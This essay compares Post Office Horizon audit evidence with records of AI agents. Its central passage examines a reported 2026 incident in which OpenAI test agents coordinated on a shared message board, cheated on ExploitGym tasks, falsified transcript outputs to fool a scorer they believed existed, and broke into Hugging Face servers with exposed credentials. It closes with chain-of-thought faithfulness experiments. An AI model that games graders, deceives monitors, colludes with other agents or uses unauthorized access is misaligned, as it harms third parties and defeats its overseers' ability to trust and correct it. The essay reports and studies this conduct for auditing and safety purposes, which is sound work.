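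For older cases, even the archived audit data no longer exists. Fujitsu originally kept audit data for 18 months, extended this to seven years in 2004, and suspended deletion in 2014. Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued, received a spreadsheet of transactions from February 2004. In *First Witness Statement of Gerald Barnes*, Barnes (2023) suggested testing the spreadsheet by making a new one from the archive with different software, but Fujitsu no longer had the data.

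### Extracts for the courtroom

Prosecutors normally received extracts from the sealed files, not the files themselves. The Post Office sent Fujitsu an audit record query, or ARQ, naming a branch and a range of dates. A Fujitsu analyst retrieved the files, filtered them, exported selected fields to a spreadsheet and posted it on a disc. A Fujitsu employee also supplied a witness statement about the data if the Post Office asked for one.

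*Third Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited* (Patterson, 2023) describes one such statement, from September 2003. The employee reported that the Forest Gate branch had called the help desk 13 times in four months, and that none of the calls concerned a fault that affected the data's integrity. She also said that the extract presented information exactly as the archive held it, apart from any filtering.

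In a 2001 letter to the Post Office, a Fujitsu director called the archive "the only source capable of being presented in Court", citing its duplicate copies and its protection against changes in storage. The Post Office similarly argued, in a document published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), that robust controls made undetected corruption extremely unlikely as data traveled from a branch to the data center and into storage.

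That could be true of nearly every transaction, and the branch's balance could still be wrong. Controls on transfer and storage can't recover a message the counter never wrote, or identify a message support staff added. Patterson, speaking for Fujitsu in 2023, could not confirm that ARQ data alone was enough for a subpostmaster to tell whether Horizon was working correctly.

### Craigpark: an error before the seal

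Fujitsu traced a discrepancy that appeared at the Craigpark branch in July 2008 to a clash between two programs. Every evening after seven o'clock, a routine locked the counter's message store for about 30 seconds. If someone was balancing the branch's accounts at that moment, the balancing program timed out after ten seconds and discarded its messages, but the screen showed that the balance had succeeded.

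The archive then preserved an incomplete account. Legacy Horizon numbered messages as it wrote them, so a message it never wrote would probably leave no gap in the numbers. A separate event log recorded the failure, but analysts didn't routinely check that log when they prepared extracts. Barnes later called the silent failure "really bad error handling".

Fujitsu had known about the fault since December 2007, when a gain of £465.73 went missing from another branch's accounts. It initially decided not to fix the fault because it was rare and a fix might cause other problems. After Craigpark it changed its mind and released a fix in late 2008.

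In January 2009 Fujitsu notified the Post Office of the fault, proposed checking the affected extracts, and drafted two paragraphs about the fault for its standard witness statement to the courts. A Post Office casework manager replied that the statements should go out without those paragraphs. Fujitsu then checked the event logs for 195 extracts and found 27 with a suspicious event. It concluded that none of these events had affected the branch's transactions or balance. The standard statement continued to omit the fault.

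That check counts in Fujitsu's favor and suggests that this fault seldom corrupted evidence. But defendants could not test that conclusion because nobody told them about the fault.

### Transactions added by support staff

Fujitsu's staff could also add transactions to a branch's records from outside. Jenkins (2017), in *Database Security in Horizon Online*, acknowledges that support staff occasionally needed to insert messages into Legacy Horizon at the data center. The audit program copied those messages along with the branch's own, and the server sealed them all.

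Jenkins pointed out that such an insertion was visible, because the number would show whether the message came from a real counter (1 to 31) or one of the data center's servers (32 to 63). The name of the person who inserted it was in the raw data but not in the standard extract. Jenkins added that a malicious insider would leave the name out.

Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer, told the High Court that staff could also work less visibly, through the branch's own counter, so that a transaction looked like the subpostmaster's. Fujitsu's witness first disputed this and later accepted it. Roll's evidence was about what staff could do and does not connect a particular false entry with a particular conviction.

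*Alan Bates and others v Post Office Limited Coyne 2 Report*, a table compiled by the Post Office's solicitors, Womble Bond Dickinson, lists five methods of changing branch data remotely across the two versions of Horizon. Jenkins maintained that a privileged user who rewrote Horizon Online's message log would almost certainly leave traces in other logs. Until July 2015, however, the system recorded only when such users logged on and off. To learn what they did in between, an investigator depended on the activity logs that staff attached to planned changes.

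### Apex Corner: thirteen transactions outside the filter

At the Apex Corner branch in London, a technical fault in March 2008 left 13 transactions, along with many others, stuck on a counter. In April, Fujitsu's support staff remotely put them back into the system under the number of a counter that did not exist in the branch, but nobody presented the insertion as the branch's work. The failure occurred in 2023, when Fujitsu prepared extracts for the former subpostmaster's appeal.

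Barnes found that the software selected files by the date of their seal and then selected transactions by the date on which they took place:

| Extract | Files it searched | Transactions it kept | Result for the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | Sealed in March, or within a few days after | Dated March | In files sealed too late to be searched |
| April 2008 | Sealed in April, or within a few days after | Dated April | In the files, but dated March |

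The 13 transactions were in the archive the whole time, under valid seals, and the check for missing numbers gave no warning. Fujitsu has since widened the search to three months of files.

The gap came to light because the former subpostmaster still had a report, dated April 10, 2008, that listed all 13 girocheques, a type of payment. Payne (2024), in *Post Office given 'unreliable' audit data in Court of Appeal case*, reports that Barnes agreed it was "highly likely" that nobody would have noticed the gap without the report. By then, ten years of legal argument over Horizon had made Fujitsu's extracts some of the most closely examined computer records in Britain.

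### Lost tapes, dropped entries and duplicates

Other failures occurred in storing and copying records, and better procedures could have prevented them. In 2001, Fujitsu could not read either of its two tapes covering a period in August 2000, and a courier then lost one of them. Backups reduced the gap in the records to less than a day. Fujitsu paid the Post Office £150,000 to settle the dispute.

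The 2003 Forest Gate extract, which came with the reassuring witness statement, was incomplete. The analyst had retrieved too much data at once, and the server had dropped 11,135 entries from one of the three requests. Fujitsu discovered this in 2004 only because the analyst was unavailable for the trial and a colleague had to repeat the work. It supplied new data and explained the omission in further statements.

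Legacy Horizon's archive had always contained duplicate records, but in 2010 new retrieval software stopped removing them. About a third of the extracts made with the new software had duplicates. Jenkins warned colleagues that any analysis of a branch's finances would give wrong results if it didn't remove them. This time, Fujitsu and the Post Office added an explanation to the witness statements.

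### From a shortfall to a thief

Suppose Horizon calculates that a branch should have £12,000 in cash, and the subpostmaster counts £10,000. Horizon may have recorded a payment twice or lost half of a correction, in which case the missing £2,000 never existed. A clerk may have given a customer too much change. An assistant or the subpostmaster may have stolen the money.

A shortfall shows that the books and the cash disagree, but not which is wrong. Robert Worden, the Post Office's own expert in the High Court, wrote in his report that accounts have to be compared with physical stock and cash from time to time because "you cannot simply look at the books" (quoted in Fraser, 2019, *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). Double-entry bookkeeping, in which the two sides of each transaction must cancel out, detects many mistakes sooner, but a transaction that is wrong on both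 sides still balances. When the books and the cash count disagreed, the Post Office generally trusted the books.

Subpostmasters had to balance their branch's accounts at the end of each four- or five-week trading period. Some who could neither explain the £2,000 shortfall nor pay it entered £12,000 as the cash in the till. They had made the entry themselves and the amount was false, so it looked like evidence of dishonesty and could support a charge of false accounting. But the entry would be identical whether the person made it to conceal a theft or to keep the branch open while looking for the mistake.

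Investigators might have told the two apart by looking for the cause of the shortfall or for the money. Computer Weekly's *Post Office investigators saw subpostmasters as enemies and that's what they became* quotes a report by Ron Warmington, whom the Post Office had hired to examine complaints about Horizon. He found that investigators "were overwhelmingly focused on obtaining an admission of false accounting" and showed little interest in why the shortfall had occurred. In many prosecutions, the Post Office never obtained the audit data.

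Seema Misra, who ran the West Byfleet branch, admitted false accounting but denied theft. In 2010 a jury convicted her of theft, and the judge sent her to prison. One of the extracts in her case contained duplicates, which Fujitsu disclosed, but an accurate explanation of them did not establish that she had taken any money.

### What the courts and the Inquiry found

In 2016, a group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office in the High Court (*Post Office Group Litigation*). At one of the trials in the case, the judge considered Fujitsu's assertion that there was "nothing wrong with the kit" in one branch and ruled that it did not amount to an investigation.

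In December 2019, Fraser (2019) ruled in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that Fujitsu could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. According to Asian Trader's *Royal wedding guest among another 12 Horizon convictions overturned*, the judge found that Legacy Horizon was "not robust" and that the robustness of the first version of Horizon Online was "questionable" and did not justify the Post Office's confidence in its accuracy. He had a higher opinion of the version introduced in 2017.

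This was a civil case about the system, so it did not decide whether anyone had stolen anything. The criminal cases reached the Court of Appeal in *Hamilton v Post Office* in 2021. Asian Trader's *Court of Appeal quashes 39 Horizon convictions* reports that 42 former subpostmasters appealed, arguing that their trials were unfair and that prosecuting them at all was an affront to the public conscience. The court accepted both arguments in 39 of the cases and quashed those convictions.

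The court defined a "Horizon case" as one in which the reliability of Horizon's data was essential to the prosecution and there was no independent evidence of an actual loss. It upheld the other three convictions because the data had not been essential to them. The judges held that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon, had failed to investigate or disclose them properly, and had in effect required defendants to prove that the system was at fault. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

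The public inquiry, chaired by Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025. That volume mostly covered the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, but Williams also found that some senior employees of the Post Office and Fujitsu knew, or should have known, that Legacy Horizon could make errors, while the Post Office insisted that its data was always accurate.

### The presumption that computers work

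English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. In criminal cases, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, usually with a certificate. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, with effect from April 2000, while the Post Office was installing Horizon.

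The commission reasoned that computers were becoming too complex and interconnected for one person to certify. It also accepted that most computer errors are either obvious at once or come from faulty input, which a certificate about the machine does not prevent. Under the presumption, the prosecution must still prove that the computer was reliable if the defendant produces evidence of a fault. Without some presumption, a court might need an expert witness whenever the prosecution relied on a breath test or phone bill.

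Lord Hoffmann expressed the same confidence in a 1997 case about a breath-testing machine whose clock was wrong. He wrote that nobody needs expertise in electronics to know whether a computer is working properly. But at Craigpark, the user saw a balance that appeared to succeed, and an expert at the counter would have seen the same thing.

The right to rebut the presumption is also of little use to a defendant who doesn't know about the system's faults. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, but subpostmasters did not have it. When the Court of Appeal quashed Kathleen Crane's fraud conviction in 2024, it found that she had been "kept in ignorance" of Horizon's defects, as The Independent reported.

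Restoring section 69 would not be enough, because Fujitsu's witness statements already resembled the certificates it required, and they reassured courts about a system whose faults they left out. Disclosure would help more. After the 2019 judgment, Stephen Mason, Paul Marshall and seven co-authors published recommendations on digital evidence, which the website Post Office Scandal describes. Under these recommendations, a party relying on a computer system would first have to hand over records such as its lists of known errors and its audit reports. If these raised doubts, that party would have to do more to prove that the evidence was reliable.

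In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested limiting any reform to software-generated evidence and leaving out material such as text messages, photographs and breath-test readings. The consultation closed that April without committing the government to a particular rule.

### Tills and agents

An auditor of AI agents is also likely to receive an extract. If the Northgate agent loses its connection for a few days and its log entries arrive late, a search by date could miss them, as Fujitsu's did. She should ask for the exact query as well as the result, and rerun it over a wider date range. She should also ask for the harness's list of known bugs. The bug that makes SWE-agent drop tool calls, for example, would matter as much to her as the evening lock did to a subpostmaster.

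If the company's staff can act through the agent's account, she needs to know how the log distinguishes their actions from the agent's. If a dashboard shows that the agent overspent, she should find out whether the figure comes from the sealed entries or from separate tables.

She also has some advantages over the Post Office's investigators. They were arguing about whether any money was missing, whereas the bank can usually confirm whether Northgate received $4,800. If the company has kept the model and its exact input, it can also run the agent again in nearly the same circumstances with one entry changed, which nobody could do with Seema Misra. Her position is worse in another respect, because an agent's account of its own reasons doesn't carry the weight of a subpostmaster's testimony. Subpostmasters knew whether they had taken money, and many said truthfully that they had not.

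It is just as tempting to infer dishonesty from a false entry when an agent wrote it. In one experiment by Dai and colleagues, the harness replaced failing test results with passing ones before the model read them. If the agent then reports that its work passed, the sealed transcript will contain a false statement that the model really wrote. A reviewer who compares that statement only with the broken code could easily conclude that the agent lied.

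## The Hugging Face break-in: inferring motives from 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task names a vulnerability in a program, and an agent proves it has exploited the vulnerability by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. On July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible began leaving messages for others in a software store they all shared. About 1,200 agents eventually used the store as a message board, mostly to help each other cheat.

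On July 10, an agent found exposed login credentials on the public internet for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents broke into the company's servers the next day, and about 700 took part before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

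Unlike a subpostmaster's entries in Horizon, the OpenAI agents' transcripts contained many reasons for what was done, because they included each model's raw chain of thought. At OpenAI's request, two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, tried to work out from these transcripts why the agents had attacked. They published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

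### How the evidence grew

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and a copy of the main message board, which had 1.2 million entries. Most entries were fragments, because agents had to split files to post them. The investigators counted about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.

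On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, they took 15 messages about the attack from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. They matched 3 of the messages to an agent. OpenAI searched harder and matched 6, and its own larger check put the share matched at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 transcripts from July 7 to 13, which it found with a simple search for the board's name.

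The investigators then repeated the test with 100 random messages. In 93 cases, they found the exact action that had posted the message. In 6 more they identified the agent but not the action, and in one they found neither. The test starts from the message board because a message with no matching action could reveal a gap in the transcripts, just as an auditor of the March emails would start from the mail gateway's log. But both records came from OpenAI, so the test could not have revealed a message that OpenAI had removed from the board along with its author's transcript, though nothing suggests that OpenAI did this.

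The early gaps mattered. Only on the third visit did the investigators learn that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

Nobody could have read all of this in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free. The model searched every transcript 12 times, each time for a particular kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. The investigators then checked selected passages themselves.

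### The reasons agents gave

To see why agents joined the attack, the investigators chose the 100 that did so in the busiest hour, around 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on July 11. An analysis agent tagged every reason for joining that it found in their transcripts:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' trajectories | 89 |
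| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent was supposed to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The scorer is the software that decides whether an agent has passed its task. Trajectories are records of earlier attempts and might contain a solution. The average agent has more than three tags, and at least 86 of the 100 must have both of the first two, so the table can't show which of those two mattered more.

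The analysis agent also chose a primary motive for each agent. It classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand the scorer or get its source code, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or trajectories. Wijk and colleagues warn that they had no time to inspect the classifications carefully, and they found these two motives hard to separate because an agent might want trajectories for something other than finding a solution. Moving 15 agents from the first group to the second would make the groups equal. The sample also leaves out the agents that started the attack and the hundreds that joined around noon.

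A tag shows only that a reason appears in the text, and controlled experiments have shown that reasoning text can omit what produced an action. Some of the text was also vague. Many agents joined without a clear idea of how Hugging Face could help them, hoping to find something interesting to share with the board. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers had reasoned that logs of earlier attempts might contain new ideas even if every attempt had failed.

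OpenAI's report says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online", whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass their tasks, but the accounts differ on what the agents hoped to get from Hugging Face. The answer depends on a mistake the agents had made about the scorer.

### A check that did not exist

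Within an hour of the first message on the board, an agent suggested how ExploitGym generated its flags, and another later confirmed the method against a real flag. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents had this universal cheat within four hours. From then on, agents on the board could compute their flags without exploiting anything. OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so agents could have submitted the computed flags and received perfect scores.

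They kept working for days instead. Someone with only the scoring rules and a log of the agents' actions would struggle to explain this. Since the agents already had the answers, the attack might look like an end in itself, perhaps an attempt to gain power or do damage.

The reasoning text and the messages supply the missing premise. The agents assumed that the scorer would also include a language model, which would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by the wrong route. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its computed flag, because the flag was now in its transcript. Several otherwise puzzling kinds of conduct follow from this belief:

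| Conduct | Purpose, given the belief |
|---|---|
| Continuing to work after learning how to compute flags | A computed flag would fail the check |
| Warning newcomers not to look at their computed flags | A newcomer's transcript would stay clean |
| Trying to falsify or erase parts of transcripts | The scorer would see an honest success |
| Searching Hugging Face for details of the scorer | The agents would know what they had to fool |

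The agents' belief was false, because OpenAI's version of the benchmark lacked the check, but they had grounds for it. The task instructions said that agents would fail if they used any other approach, and the agents had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader wrote that the agents had confabulated the check. Another replied that the benchmark's public code does penalize a flag first seen by an unintended route, and the first reader conceded that the agents' inference was reasonable.

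The false belief also helps decide between the two accounts of the motive. An answer alone was useless to an agent that could already compute its flag. A legitimate solution would have been valuable because it would have satisfied the imagined check, but many agents were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They needed to make a cheat look honest, so they needed to know what the scorer examined. For those agents, the evidence favors Wijk and colleagues. An agent whose task could be solved legitimately could have wanted what OpenAI describes.

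### Evidence from what the agents did

The agents expressed their belief in a strict scorer in messages as well as in private reasoning. The agent that started the board passed its research on to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. It explained that agents on the board already knew how to compute flags but that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", meaning it would check how an agent got its flag. The newcomer then organized hundreds of agents to work on this problem, and more than 15% of the assignments it sent were directly about manipulating transcripts. The agents probably would not have done so much work because of a belief they were only pretending to hold in their reasoning.

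To use a message as evidence about an agent, an investigator has to know who wrote it, but the board let any agent post under any name. On July 13, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, agents began signing important messages. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published public keys and signed a total of 429 messages. Only an agent's own announcement connected its key to a name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators instead established who wrote a message by finding the transcript in which an agent posted it.

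Actions that risk an agent's own task are harder to dismiss than its words. Some agents took this risk to gather information for the others, either by ending their own runs early or by doing things that might disable the program they were supposed to exploit. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then agreed to end its run after others pressed it. An agent that cared only about its own score would not normally do this, but this one believed it was poisoned and had almost no chance of succeeding, so it thought it had little to lose. Its choice is therefore strong evidence that it held this false belief and weaker evidence of altruism. The agent that had first proposed such experiments on the scorer abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

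The newcomer that had become the main organizer hoped Hugging Face also hosted the programs under test, and asked other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that cared about its task and had no particular interest in Hugging Face would behave this way. But the organizer's transcript ends soon afterward, so it may have run out of budget rather than lost interest.

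The tags may understate how much the agents helped each other. Only 21 of the 100 gave helping as a reason for joining, but agents usually shared their discoveries freely, even when this did nothing for their own tasks. But OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and the agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions. If so, they may have shared out of learned habit, without a motive.

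Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the attack. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged that what they were doing was unintended. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another recognized the activity as malicious and refused to join. The investigators also searched all the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did.

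### Missing stretches, estimated times and false outputs

Most of the transcripts are incomplete. Some stop too early, and others have gaps because the agent's software environment reset, which wiped the recent past from both the transcript and the agent's memory. One agent noticed messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the activity on the board from July 7 to 13. Some agents considered triggering a reset to erase evidence of cheating. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded, but a successful attempt could have erased its own traces.

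The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for the actions in between. The investigators looked for moments when an agent learned the time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and spaced the other actions evenly between them. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbors. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test understates the error for other actions, because the known times tend to cluster, so a hidden time usually had another known time close to it.

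Timing errors of a few minutes hardly affect an account of events that took several days, but they can change who appears to have done something first. One transcript seemed to contain a falsified output from before the message board existed. The investigators suspect that the estimated time was wrong, that the entries were out of order, or that the output wasn't falsified.

At least 96 transcripts, or over 7% of the total, contain tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. The true number is probably higher, because the sweep missed several cases the investigators knew about from other evidence. In one transcript, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test, part of the effort to fool the imagined scorer. More careful falsification might leave no trace, but the investigators reply that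 they would then expect to see some attempts of intermediate quality, and they saw none.

OpenAI's report says none of the manipulation attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This seems to conflict with the false outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors read a different log, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to edit a transcript afterward. Wijk and colleagues saw no such edit succeed.

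Some tool outputs in the falsified transcripts were false, and the agents' reasoning text helped to expose them because agents wrote that their falsification had worked. This reverses the ranking of evidence that Dai and colleagues used, which put a tool's output above the agent's own words. The agents showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. The investigators suggest that the models may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. This makes the stated motives more credible than if the agents had written them for an audience, but the text could still have left motives out.

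### What a seal would have added

OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no evidence of redaction. If OpenAI had sealed the transcripts and sent an outside party a checkpoint each day, the investigators could have confirmed that nobody had changed the entries since. This protection was more important for the message board, which OpenAI copied on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the board materially, but they can't rule it out. With a checkpoint from the end of July 13, they could have checked whether the entries made by then had changed since.

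Regular outside timestamps would have removed much of the guesswork about times. Numbered entries would have exposed the missing stretches, provided the recorder kept counting when an agent's environment reset, but neither measure would have recovered the missing content.

The 96 transcripts would have passed every check, like the false logs in the aider experiment, because the outputs were already false when they reached the log. The transcripts accurately recorded what the model had read, but not what the computer had done. To detect the difference reliably, the investigators would have needed a ledger outside the harness, on a system that the agents could not reach. In July, the agents could reach much of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which ruled out those systems.

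A seal would also have preserved the message wrongly describing OpenAI's scorer as strict, and only someone who knew how the scorer worked could have recognized the mistake.

### What the investigators could not test

A counterfactual rerun could test whether the false belief was a cause of the attack. Someone would give the main model the same task and history, tell it truthfully that only the flag counts, and see whether it still attacks Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't try this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model and cut off access even for its own researchers. Their conclusions about that model come entirely from records of what it had already done.

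They also couldn't trace the behavior to its origins in training, which was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI did that itself. It reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, but that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

OpenAI also found that its training had rewarded cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing it, but it gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication between agents both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident. The main model had also trained during a period when agents were using an earlier message board. This is a plausible account of how the behavior developed, but a trend during training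 doesn't establish a cause. Wijk and colleagues also did not check OpenAI's claims.

OpenAI did change the conditions in one set of preliminary experiments, and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI uses for its products. The bare test conditions therefore seem to be part of the cause. OpenAI changed the software and the instructions together, so the result doesn't separate their effects. It is also weak evidence of motive, because a model that follows an instruction to stay within bounds may be pursuing the same outcome by permitted means.

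The investigators' dependence on AI readers was another weakness. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft graph. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled the change diagnostics. The analysis agent that described this did not make clear that the label was deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked to review the case, replied that the first might have overstated the problem.

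GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. This matters for questions of motive, because the same passage can support a charitable or a harsh description. Their finding that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans, as opposed to automated checks, depends on how such passages are read. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression but had not finished their own search for severe deception.

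### The terms of access

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. The period formally began on June 26, but almost all the data came from July 7 or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped an earlier message board on July 6, so they had little evidence of how the agents came to use such boards.

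The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigators to seven questions. They could not investigate whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It allowed only thirty verbatim excerpts from the reasoning text, so many of the published examples are paraphrases, and it removed some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment apart from the free computing. They also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, but they stand by their claims.

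Some LessWrong commenters were harsher. One praised the investigators' work but argued that nobody should call a report independent when its subject can cut the text and refuse access next time. The same commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Others objected to the narrow scope and to the use of a participating model to read the transcripts. One commenter defended OpenAI, pointing out that it had let the investigators return twice when their first data proved inadequate.

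The criticism weakens some findings more than others. A company that controls the text has more reason to remove embarrassing findings than to add them, so the evidence of falsified transcripts is, if anything, more credible because it was left in. The finding that attempts to deceive humans seemed rare is more open to doubt, because it is reassuring for OpenAI and outsiders can't check it without the transcripts.

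METR had already proposed how companies should handle such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026), it wants them to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it. METR's own report in May had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The investigations it proposes would ask what motives drove the behavior and how training and deployment had produced them. The access it wants goes well beyond what OpenAI granted:

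| METR's proposal | Access in this investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | GPT-5.6 Sol as an analysis tool; no access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with some activity missing |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
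| Remove parts of the training data and study the effect | Outside the agreed scope |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would also require the developer to keep the models available. OpenAI had stopped running the main model by July 25, four days before it reached its agreement with the investigators.

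## The unmentioned hint: when a genuine record of reasoning leaves out the cause

In the Northgate transcript, the model gives the due date and the approved supplier as its reasons for paying. Even if the model really wrote that explanation, it may have left out the small print that made it pay. The motive tags in the Hugging Face investigation are based on the same kind of text. To measure how often such text omits a cause, researchers plant one and then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

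### The hint experiment

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. A researcher asks the question again, adding a hint that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model still answers B, or moves to A, the researcher discards the case. If it switches to D, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer where the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Asking again with the hint is a counterfactual rerun, which lets the researcher identify a cause of the answer without relying on the reasoning.

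In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young credits the method to Turpin and colleagues. In 2023 they added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) used six types of hint. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

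Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions, and always hinted at a wrong answer. One type of hint only reordered the options. The other five added text, and two automatic graders judged the reasoning:

| Hint added to the question | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keyword search and AI panel |
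|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without authorization | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

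By Claude Sonnet 4's count, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of the 10,276 cases. In the other 3,115, the explanation left out the hint, even though it had apparently changed the answer.

The graders disagree most about the professor hint because they applied different standards. The second grader first searched for phrases such as "expert believes" and counted any match as an acknowledgment, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. If a model writes that the professor favors D, says it will solve the problem independently, and then argues for D, the keyword search counts that as an acknowledgment. But a reader who believes the model's account would conclude that the professor didn't affect the answer.

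The rates also vary widely between models, from 39.7% to 89.9% by Claude Sonnet 4's count, with no clear relation to model size. Even the same model's rate can differ between experiments. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's experiment, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the grader used a broader definition, and that the provider may have updated the model. The Northgate reviewer therefore can't use a published rate to determine how likely her own transcript is to leave something out.

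Even a model that acknowledges a hint may do so only in its reasoning. In a rougher count by keyword, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The prompt asked only for a single answer, not an explanation, so this evidence is too weak to support Young's conclusion that models suppress what they know. It does show that a company can lose most of these acknowledgments if it keeps an agent's final messages but discards its reasoning.

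Some omissions look like ordinary mistakes. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to reason more faithfully, gives an example in which planted metadata listed a wrong answer, 0.24609375. A model trained by an older method set up the correct multiplication, 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625, but gave the result as 0.24609375 instead of 0.234375. The same model answered correctly without the hint. An auditor who checked the multiplication would find the error, but with only this transcript she would probably attribute it to bad arithmetic.

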